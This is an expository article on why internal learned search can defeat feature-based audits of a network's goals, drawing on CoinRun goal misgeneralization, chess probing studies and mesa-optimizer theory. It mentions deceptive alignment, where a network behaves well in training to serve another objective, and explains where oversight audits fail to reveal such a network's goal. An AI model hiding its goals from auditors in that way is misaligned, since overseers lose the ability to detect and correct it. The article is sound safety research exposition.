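# Why hidden internal search undermines feature-based audits of learned goals

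## Learned goals, feature-based audits and search inside a network

A feature-based audit is an attempt to identify the goals a trained neural network has learned. The auditor lists the properties of a situation that the network represents internally and measures how much each one affects its output. This approach suits a network that responds directly to the present situation. But a network may also predict what will happen next and compare the predicted outcome with a goal. A complete list of facts about the present situation could then leave out that goal. The problem comes from AI safety research, where people want to know what a system will pursue in situations its training didn't cover. Much of the evidence comes from networks that play games.

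### Why a learned goal can differ from the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The network usually has two outputs. The *policy* assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. The *value function* estimates the reward still to come from the present situation. *Understanding RL Vision* studies an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, where the only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting a coin. The value function there amounts to the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced slightly for each time step of delay.

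Training favours whatever computation earned reward in the training situations, but it does not copy the reward into the network. Several different computations may have earned reward equally well. A network's *learned goal* is what its choices tend to bring about because of how it computes them, and this may not match the reward.

The best-known early demonstration of a mismatch used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. They then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agents still dodged hazards competently, but they generally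 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

Counting coins would be a poor way to notice this failure, because an agent that runs to the right collects many of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues found that, in this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

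The same experiments make it harder to attribute a single goal to a network. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, while the end of the level raised the value sharply. The value function therefore favoured the end wall, but the policy did not. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the value estimate peaked just before the wall. An auditor who had looked only at the value function would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

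The CoinRun experiments show that a learned goal can differ from the reward, but they leave open whether the agent plans. Langosco and colleagues note that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that score well on its own objective.

### Static features and heuristics

A *static feature* is a property of the present situation that one can determine without working out future moves. In chess, the standard example is material, the total value of each side's pieces. Having both bishops is another.

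A *heuristic* is a rule that maps present features to a score or an action without considering future moves. "More material is better" is a heuristic for scoring. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give an example of a heuristic for choosing moves. A network might play a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, purely because of how the pieces stand on the board. Such a rule often wins material without representing the capture that follows.

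A feature is static if one can state it without calculating ahead. Being a function of the current position is not enough, because every fact about the best continuation is also, mathematically, a function of that position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a chess concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. This includes material and bishop pairs, but also whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which nobody can establish without trying the move.

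### How a feature-based audit works

McGrath and colleagues studied what AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, had learned about chess. They did not set out to find its goal, but their work contains most of the parts of a feature-based audit.

The auditor first needs a list of features. One way to get it is to start from human concepts and test for each with a *probe*, a small model that tries to read the concept from the network's activations (the numbers its intermediate layers compute for a given input). For a concept with continuous values, McGrath and colleagues used a linear probe,

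g(z) = w·z + b,

where z is the vector of activations at one layer, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. They fitted it on 100,000 positions to make g(z) match the true value of the concept, and scored it on positions it had not seen. Each layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to find accidental patterns, so they added a penalty that pushes most entries of w to zero. They took many of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more themselves. As controls they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers. The raw-board control matters because a probe can count pieces straight from the input, and its success there says nothing about what the network computes.

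Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* try to discover features without a prior list. The difficulty they address is that a network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so that a single unit responds to several unrelated things. As the textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that expands an activation vector x into a much longer vector c,

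c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

and then tries to rebuild x from c. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the W and b terms are learned weights. Training penalises two things, errors in the reconstruction and activity in c. The second penalty leaves only a few entries of c active for any one input, and each entry then has a better chance of standing for one recognisable thing. Some versions impose the limit directly: *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which applies the method to robot-control policies, allows 64 active features out of 2,048.

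A person still has to work out what each discovered feature means. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features found in an agent that plays a rule-based game with human-defined concepts, such as the shape the agent selected. Its autoencoder is also trained to predict the agent's action scores from c, which makes it more likely to keep information relevant to behaviour.

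With a list in hand, the auditor measures how each feature relates to the output. McGrath and colleagues took six Stockfish concepts (material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats) and fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's value output from them:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b),

where c is now the list of concept values and tanh squeezes the result between −1 and 1. The fitted weights w show how strongly each concept goes with a high value. Material began to carry weight at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. In a separate fit on piece counts alone, the weights settled near the values that chess books give.

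These weights are correlations. A probe may likewise be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, a possibility McGrath and colleagues raise about their own results. So the auditor intervenes, which can be done in several ways.

*Activation patching* runs the network on two inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one that differs only in some detail, such as an added pawn. The experimenter copies one component's activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and lets the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, that component carried information the network needed about the detail.

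*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its activations to zero, to see what the network then gets wrong. It needs no second input, but is less precise because it removes everything the component was carrying.

One can also edit the weights. *Understanding RL Vision* traced the value function of its CoinRun agent back to features for coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects, then edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures from other causes barely changed. This is good evidence that the network used the feature. But the unedited agent failed on 32.20% of levels when the buzzsaws were truly invisible, which shows that the network also had other ways of detecting them.

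In the last step, the auditor infers a goal from the list. If material and king safety raise the value of a position, and interventions confirm this, the auditor concludes that the network pursues material and a safe king. McGrath and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and treat their weights as a surrogate for AlphaZero's "style".

In CoinRun, the inference can fail even without any planning. *Understanding RL Vision* found that a visible coin contributed to a high value estimate, in a game where the coin always stood at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues varied the coin and the stage of the level separately, the coin's effect vanished. The two teams studied different networks on slightly different versions of the game, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. But an audit that uses only levels like those in training cannot separate two features that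 always occur together. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) report signs that their CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a feature list would have worked well for that agent, because a network can hardly be pursuing an object it does not represent.

### Plan, look-ahead and search

People often say that a network "plans" when they mean one of three things. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that separate the weakest claim from the strongest. Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

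A *plan*, for them, is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if it passes two tests. A simple probe must be able to read the future actions from the network's present internal state with sufficient accuracy. And when an experimenter edits that state so that the probe reads a different action, the agent must go on to take the different action. Their edit is the smallest one that does the job. If h is the activation vector, p the probe's direction and α the reading they want, the new vector is

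h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

which raises the probe's reading to α and leaves h alone if the reading is already that high. The second test is there because a probe can decode information that the network never uses.

*Look-ahead*, as Jenner and colleagues use the term, means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. Taufeeque and colleagues do not define it. In one of Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Seen on its own, the first move throws away a knight. A network looks ahead if it picks the knight move because it represents the rook move that comes two turns later. A network could represent a plan without looking ahead. It might choose its first move by heuristic and then compute the moves that would probably follow, in which case editing the represented third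 move would change the third move but not the first.

*Search* is a stronger claim than look-ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The plans may be incomplete and the network may evaluate them with rough heuristics, but it must choose among several. A network that follows the knight sacrifice to checkmate and then plays it is using look-ahead. To count as search, it would also have to compare where the sacrifice leads with where another move leads, such as a quiet rook move. Jenner and colleagues state that they tested for look-ahead, not search.

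Researchers do not use "planning" and "search" uniformly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. This definition requires more than representing a plan, but it does not explicitly require the agent to choose among rival plans. An agent that plans in this sense may therefore not be searching in the sense used by Taufeeque and colleagues.

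Hidden internal search is different from search that runs outside a network. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose network Jenner and colleagues studied, both pair a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a human-written program that repeatedly calls the network to evaluate possible continuations. Anyone can read that program and see what it maximises. Hidden internal search would be a procedure that training had produced in the network's weights, with no source code to read.

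A network that searches must have some way to tell good predicted outcomes from bad ones. Its *target* is whatever it checks those outcomes against. An auditor could probe the network for every static feature of the present position, fit a weight to each, and confirm the weights by patching and ablation. The question is whether even a complete list of these features and weights can reveal the network's goal.

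## The case that a searching network's goal lies in its planner's target

For a network that searches, a short argument suggests that it cannot. The argument starts from what a planner computes. Write s for the present situation and U for the target, treated as a function that gives every possible end state a number. A planner that predicts the results of its plans correctly scores the present situation as

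V(s) = max U(e), taken over all end states e reachable from s.

A situation is worth as much as the best outcome the planner can reach from it. Against an opponent, an outcome counts as reachable only if the planner can force it. Where chance matters, the planner scores each plan by its average outcome. The argument is the same in both cases.

Present features have no term of their own in this formula, so they change V(s) only by changing which end states are reachable. Suppose a chess network searches with checkmate as its only target. An extra rook will usually raise the score it gives a position, because the rook makes checkmate easier to force. But in the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, where White gives up a knight and soon mates with a rook, the network would give the position its highest possible score after the knight is gone. An auditor who fitted weights over many positions would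 find a substantial weight on material, although material is not the target.

The full argument has four premises:

1. The network generates possible plans, predicts where each one ends, and scores those end states with U.
2. Its output, whether a value or an action, follows from those scores.
3. U is a separable part of the computation, so the same planner could run with a different U.
4. The auditor has only static features of the present situation, with a weight for each.

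The outcomes the network tends to bring about then depend on U. The auditor's weights depend on U too, but also on what the environment makes reachable from each situation, and the fit does not separate the two influences. Networks with different targets can therefore produce the same weights. In that case, even a complete list does not identify the goal.

U can be something simple. A planner that looks four moves ahead and counts the pieces in the position it predicts has material as its target. Conventional chess engines do roughly this, with a more elaborate count. But the auditor's list describes the current position, not the predicted one in which the planner counts pieces.

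### A worked example with two switches

A toy case shows how badly such an audit can fail. A robot sits on a conveyor belt that leads to a door. The door opens if exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on. If it opens, the belt carries the robot inside; otherwise the robot stays outside. The robot cannot touch the switches, so each setting leads to only one end state.

Two networks predict the end state correctly but have opposite targets. The first network's target is being inside, so its U is 1 for inside and 0 for outside. These values are reversed for the second network, whose target is being outside.

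| a | b | End state | Score if the target is "inside" | Score if the target is "outside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | outside | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | inside | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | inside | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | outside | 0 | 1 |

The auditor sees the four settings equally often and fits a linear regression to each network's scores:

score ≈ w_a·a + w_b·b + c.

In the network with the "inside" target, the scores are 0 and 1 when a is off, and 1 and 0 when a is on. Both pairs average 0.5, so turning a on makes no difference on average, and neither does turning b on. Because the switches vary independently, the best fit has w_a = w_b = 0 and c = 0.5. It predicts 0.5 for every setting, so R², the share of the variation in the scores that the fit explains, is 0. The network with the "outside" target has the opposite goal but the same averages, so the audit produces the same fit for both networks.

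The auditor now gets the predicted end state, I, which is 1 for inside and 0 for outside. One network's score is I and the other's is 1 − I. Both fits have R² = 1, and the sign of the weight on I shows which goal the network has.

Interventions don't help an auditor tell the networks apart if the auditor records only average effects. Forcing a on raises the "inside" network's score by 1 when b is off and lowers it by 1 when b is on, so the effects can cancel in the average. An auditor who kept the individual results, or who added the product of a and b to the list of features, could distinguish the networks.

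The features in this example cancel exactly because the four settings are evenly balanced. Real features seldom do. In chess, for example, material correlates with winning, and McGrath and colleagues found a weight on it in AlphaZero. But a good fit can mislead an auditor more than a bad one. Suppose b was off in every setting the auditor looked at. The "inside" network's score then equals a exactly, R² is 1, and the auditor would conclude that the network aims to have switch a on. If someone later leaves b on, that conclusion gives the wrong score for every setting.

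The value function becomes even less informative if the robot can act. Suppose it can flip switch a once before the belt moves. Both end states are now reachable from every setting, so both networks give all four settings a score of 1, and even a perfect description of V would no longer reveal the target. The difference shows up only in the actions. The network with the "inside" target flips the switch when a and b match, and the other flips it when they differ. A linear regression of those flips on a and b again shows no effect of either switch. The value functions of capable planners in forgiving environments will tend to be similarly uninformative, because such planners can reach their targets from almost anywhere.

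### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for the idea that a trained network might contain its own search and its own target. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Whether a network is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and purposeful-looking behaviour is not enough to make it one.

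Training is itself a search, through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected reward. In a mesa-optimizer, the network's own search has a second criterion, the *mesa-objective*, which is U under another name. They summarise the relation in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where
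π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π for a policy and E for an average over situations. Training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. With those weights, the network picks the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective. The first line evaluates the mesa-objective only through the resulting policy, so training doesn't rule out any mesa-objective that leads to good training scores.

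The mesa-objective still determines every action after training ends, when the base objective no longer has any effect. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect behaviour in unfamiliar situations to follow the mesa-objective. A mesa-optimizer whose target was the end of the level would ignore a moved coin, just as the CoinRun agents did.

Hubinger and colleagues also point to TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that estimates the value of each action by running a tree search over predicted future states. TreeQN's designers built the search in by hand, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity could learn something similar. An auditor who regressed such a network's values on present features would be in the same position as the robot's auditor.

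Why would training produce a search that nobody asked for? One of their reasons is a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning a separate response to each kind of situation, or on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. If building that ability costs f(x) bits, each kind of situation receives

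(P − f(x))/N + x.

Training must divide the rest of its budget among all N kinds, whereas the network's own search applies in full to each. Differentiating shows that x is best where f′(x) = N, so another bit of search is worth building as long as it uses less than N bits of training. More varied environments therefore favour more search. Hubinger and colleagues add an argument from compression: a general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn through one long maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions may favour search.

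The paper acknowledges that its model rests on questionable simplifications, and it also lists pressures against learned search. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without search. Search takes time whenever the network acts, so a training process that penalises time will favour ready-made heuristics. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search may not improve performance. A hand-written tree search around the network, like AlphaZero's, could also leave less for an internal search to contribute. The paper makes learned search plausible in varied environments but does not establish that any particular network has it.

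### Why behaviour need not settle the matter

An obvious alternative is to ignore the internals and watch what the network does. This works for the robot, since a single trial in which it is free to flip the switch shows which target it has.

Tests like this fail when they do not separate the candidate goals. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment where pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamp light will behave identically. A further test could distinguish them, such as cutting the wire and seeing whether the agent still presses. But the tester must first think of the button and the lamp as rival goals, and a rich environment has a great many possible rivals. A capable network might even perform well in training because doing so served some other objective, which Hubinger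 and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

There is also an ambiguity that no number of tests can remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether one can work out what people want from what they do, given that people often plan badly. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. They then suppose that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The observer's task is to split that policy into a planner and a reward function such that

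p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Even complete knowledge of behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out planners like that, however contrived they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function yields the policy. Yet several absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward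 function that gives 1 for whatever the agent was going to do anyway.

Simplicity does not distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel, and its program is only a few symbols longer. A robot that always gets itself inside may equally have a competent planner whose target is being inside or a planner that always chooses the worst plan available for its target of being outside.

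The difference between the two descriptions matters to an auditor when the planner changes. Until then, both predict the same action in every situation, and an auditor who knew the whole policy would have nothing left to predict. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans as well as a robot whose target is a clean floor, but it would stop if its belief were corrected. More training, more knowledge or more time to search could each change how a network plans without changing its target, and an auditor could not tell from its earlier behaviour what it would do afterwards.

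Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes a reasonable programming language, because how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a sensible account of a human being is longer than the absurd ones. They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless, but an observer must add what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or how rational the agent is, and observation alone cannot supply these. For a network that wins nearly all its games, it is reasonable to assume a competent planner. That assumption rules out the perverse planner but not the greedy one, which is rewarded for whatever it does and is therefore optimal for its own reward.

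Later work starts from stronger assumptions and still finds limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on how well an observer with only behavioural data can predict the agent in new environments. In language models, the agent's beliefs are usually uncertain as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an action is evidence of a goal only given some belief, so an observer who knows neither the goal nor the belief can explain the same action in many ways. It also raises the possibility that there is no fact about which explanation is correct. Reading the beliefs directly can reduce the uncertainty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extracts an agent's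 plans and its representation of its surroundings from its activations during a navigation task. Researchers can then compare the agent's behaviour with that representation as well as with the true layout.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a reason to look inside the network, because it concerns observers who have only the policy, and the internals contain more information. A network that scores outcomes and picks the highest differs physically from one that picks the lowest, even if the two always act alike. But the auditor must still work out which part does the scoring.

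### Early proposals to read the target directly

Several people took up that task on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where alignment researchers post informal work. In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem*, Colognese proposed detecting all of a system's objectives during training, evaluating them, and shutting the system down if they would lead to irreversibly bad outcomes.

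A follow-up, *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*, argues that an agent that reliably steers towards an outcome must have some information about that outcome, because it has to tell the actions that lead there from those that don't. The agent must have this information before the outcome occurs, so an overseer who detected it would have time to act. In a thermostat, the information is the set temperature. In a planner, it lies in the function that evaluates predicted outcomes. According to the post, such information will probably be extremely hard to find in a neural network.

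*Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* works through an example that shows why. Its author warns that the post is of low quality, and nobody trained the network it describes, but the reasoning is easy to check. A mouse in a maze has to reach a yellow star, and the maze also contains a red gem. The planner simulates every plan up to some length and scores the end state as

U = −(|m_x − s_x| + |m_y − s_y|),

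where m is the mouse's position at the end of the plan and s is the star's. The score is highest, at zero, when the mouse is on the star.

Every quantity in this formula is an ordinary feature that a probe could read, such as the position of the mouse or the star. A probe could also read the position of the gem, which the evaluation function receives but does not use. The target, "reach the star", lies in how the function combines its inputs, not in any single weight or activation. The post therefore suggests finding the evaluation function, feeding it many imagined states and seeing which ones score highest. For the two-switch robot, it would be enough to compare the scores for "inside" and "outside". The author thinks the hardest step is finding the relevant part of the network and recognising it as an evaluation function.

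In 2023 Colognese and a co-author who writes as Jozdien turned these ideas into a research agenda, *High-level interpretability*. They define an objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to select actions that lead to its target outcome, a definition that covers heuristics as well as search. They compared three maze-playing networks with the same architecture. One navigated to a piece of cheese, one headed for the top-right corner, and one had random weights. They predicted that if the cheese was part of the first network's objective, its location would be easier to read from that network's middle and later layers than from those of the other two, and they found that it was. In a second experiment the mazes also contained a red gem. Probes on the cheese-seeking network's later layers could read the positions of the cheese and the mouse, but they read the gem's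 position only about as well as probes on the random network did.

These results are a weak test of the idea, and Colognese and Jozdien present them as exploratory. Probes also found the cheese in the random network at better than the baseline rate, because the image of the maze partly survives as it passes through the layers. A commenter corrected the claim that probes measure how much information a layer holds about the cheese. The raw image always holds at least as much as any later layer, so a probe can show only how easy the information is to use. More seriously, Colognese and Jozdien had no way to locate the action-selection mechanism, so they looked at the middle and later layers, where they expected it to be. The cheese's location is also a static feature of the maze, and a network that ran on heuristics would need it too.

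An informal experiment in *Trying to isolate objectives* bears more directly on whether the target is a separable part of the network. Its author trained a small network at length on one reward, then on an unrelated reward in the same environment. If the network stored its knowledge of the environment apart from its target, the second round of training should have changed mainly the target. The author subtracted the weight changes from that round from the original weights, hoping to get a network that avoided the second reward, then briefly retrained the network to repair general damage. The retrained network showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward.

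The author attributes the failure to two assumptions. One was that the network computes its policy afresh from its knowledge and its objective, but the second round of training had probably changed the policy itself. The other was that reversing a change in the weights would reverse the goal. A single, admittedly rough attempt can't show that the network had no separable target, but we would expect this result if it had none.

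### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the network searching, but it is unclear what would count as evidence of search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Learned search could also look very different from the formula for V(s). NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that people rarely solve problems by listing complete plans. A chess player may search for threats, because every successful plan has to deal with them. A network that searched this way might never represent the end states that an auditor was looking for. *Searching for Searching for Search* describes the hope that finding a network's search process would reveal the goal that drives it, but judges that the project has such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

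Even a network that searches might have goals that its search does not explain. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

The search must also determine the output. A network might run a planner and then act on a heuristic anyway, or use the planner only to break ties. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an essay that proposes replacing the target inside a network's search, raised a subtler problem. The commenter argued that no network has the computing power to compare every plan. It might compare ten, or a million, and its behaviour would then depend mostly on how it generated those plans. The maximum in V(s) would run over only the plans the network proposes, which may be a small and biased selection of those available. If the robot could flip its switch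 but only generated plans that ended inside, it would always go inside, even if its evaluation function scored "outside" higher. An auditor who read the target perfectly would wrongly predict that the robot would go outside.

The remaining assumption is that the target is a separable part of the search. This holds for search programs that people write. In Monte Carlo tree search the target is an evaluation function, and in A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, it is the coordinates of the destination. NicholasKees and janus give a reason to expect something similar in a learned search, provided it is general enough. Such a search would break a problem into subproblems and need to accept a different target for each. They add that nobody knows what form a learned target would take or how it would connect to the rest of the search.

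A target also doesn't have to be wholly inside the network. *Trying to isolate objectives* suggests that a network might contain only a pointer, a representation that refers to something in the environment, and get its objective from whatever is there. Someone who located the pointer would still have to find out what it refers to, and the network's goal could change even if its weights didn't.

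## The reply that plans and targets are features too

The case against feature-based audits limits the auditor to static features of the present situation, but a defender of these audits can reject that limit. If a network predicts where its plans will end, it must represent those predictions somewhere, and the auditor can look for them and add them to the list of features.

### The encoding argument

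A network chooses an action using only its input, its weights and the activations it computes from them. If a predicted checkmate influences the choice, some activations must carry the prediction. If the network scores checkmate above other outcomes, its weights or activations must produce the higher score. Even a target that the network takes from its surroundings can influence the choice only through the input and the activations.

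The same argument applies to the value function. A planner may examine thousands of continuations to compute V(s), but V(s) is still a function of the present situation s. Some list of features therefore reproduces it exactly, since the list could contain just V itself. On this view, an audit that misses the goal has used a poor list of features and needs a better one.

Auditors have already read features that represent what may happen after the current position. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to tell whether AlphaZero's opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The probes became more accurate with each successive layer of the network, and the researchers concluded that the network itself performs at least one move of look-ahead. Other teams have since read moves further ahead from chess and Sokoban networks. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of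 Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) searches for such features without listing them in advance. It compares the best line of play from a position with a worse one, so that a feature can represent something about how the game unfolds.

But it is not enough for a feature to be encoded somewhere. A chess position determines its own best continuation, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out that continuation itself from any network that preserves the position, even one that never looks ahead. McGrath and colleagues therefore used simple linear probes, which can find only what is easy to read from the network. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which probed a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, also added a control. It trained the same kind of probe on boards whose cells it had rearranged by a fixed random scheme, and credited the network only with accuracy above that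 control.

Simple probes have the opposite weakness and can miss a feature the network does represent. Suppose a network represents a capturable queen with a different unit for each square the queen could stand on. A probe limited to a few units will read those for the squares where such captures are most common and miss the rest. McGrath and colleagues give this hypothetical example to explain why an imperfect probe score does not show that the information is absent.

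### Adding the missing product

The two-switch robot shows how much a better list can achieve. Its door opens if exactly one of the switches a and b is on. A linear regression on a and b explained none of the variation in either network's scores. If the auditor adds the product ab to the list, the fit for the network with the "inside" target becomes

V = a + b − 2ab.

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four settings, so R² rises from 0 to 1. For the network with the "outside" target, the fit is V = 1 − a − b + 2ab, which is also perfect. Every weight has the opposite sign, so the audit can now tell the two networks apart.

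The same method works for any number of switches. If n features are each on or off, a weighted sum of the features and all their products can reproduce any score exactly, but it can need 2ⁿ weights, counting the constant. Suppose the robot had 20 switches and the door opened whenever an odd number of them were on. The formula would then have 1,048,575 nonzero terms, and the auditor would need to observe every setting of the switches to fit them all. A single feature that records whether an odd number of switches are on could replace all these terms, and so could the predicted end state. The defender is right that a sufficient list of features always exists, but an auditor who doesn't already know which features to combine may not be able to find it or read it.

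Designers of chess programs give their networks features that combine simpler facts. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish's evaluation network takes inputs that describe where each piece stands relative to a king. If an input is on only when the king is on one square and a rook is on another, it is a product in the same sense as ab.

### When the door is rewired

The formula a + b − 2ab has variables for the switches but none for the inside of the building. This matters only if the connection between the switches and the inside of the building changes.

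Suppose the networks have a third input, m, which shows how the door is wired. When m is 0, the door opens if exactly one switch is on, as before. When m is 1, it opens only if both are on. The planner could read m all along, but m was 0 throughout the audit. Someone now rewires the door, so m becomes 1. The network with the "inside" target predicts the new end states correctly, and its score becomes ab.

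| a | b | Score from the auditor's formula | Planner's score after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula is wrong in three of the four settings, even though the network's target has not changed. Its R² on those three is −3, so it does much worse than guessing the average score every time.

The obvious response is to put m on the list as well. A formula that covers both kinds of wiring is

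V = a + b − 2ab − m(a + b − 3ab).

But every term that contains m is zero while m is zero, so the audit data fit equally well whatever weights those terms have. Collecting more data with the old wiring wouldn't determine those weights, and neither would flipping the switches experimentally. The auditor has to vary the wiring, and so must first suspect that it matters.

The predicted end state, I, does better, because the "inside" network's score equals I under both kinds of wiring. The defender's strongest point is that a description in terms of outcomes stays correct when the way to reach them changes.

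The auditor still has to find the right activation. Under the old wiring, "the robot will end up inside" and "exactly one switch is on" are true in the same settings, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. A probe meant to predict where the robot ends up might read a part of the network that only compares the switches, and it would then give the wrong answer after the rewiring. As McGrath and colleagues note, testing a probe on new positions will not reveal this mistake if the two properties also go together in those positions.

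The usual solution is to change one property while holding the other fixed, but in chess the rules can make that impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so an intervention on one concept also changes another. Editing the network's activations directly avoids this constraint, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces, where its output may be meaningless.

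### How much static concepts explain in chess networks

How much this matters in practice depends on how much of a real value function static concepts leave unexplained. The AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues is easy to overinterpret.

Its best-known figure concerns the overall score that Stockfish 8 gives a position. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes could predict this score from AlphaZero's activations after ten layers with an r² above 0.75. This is striking because AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet its network held information close to a human-designed evaluation. But the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's own value output the human concepts explain, which is what an auditor needs to know.

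Their fit of six Stockfish concepts to the value output comes closer. They used 100,000 positions for the fit and kept 30,000 for testing. They minimised the absolute error because minimising the squared error undervalued the pieces. Space, which measures how much territory a side controls, received a low weight and only late in training, while imbalance contributed almost nothing. The paper's main text gives these weights but not how closely the formula fits, so it ranks the concepts without showing how much of the value function lies outside them.

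McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was most wrong. In 12 of these the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often midway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation can ignore such a capture because the engine's search plays out the exchange before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, possibly in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture in advance. The largest disagreements between the static evaluation and the network's representation were therefore about upcoming moves.

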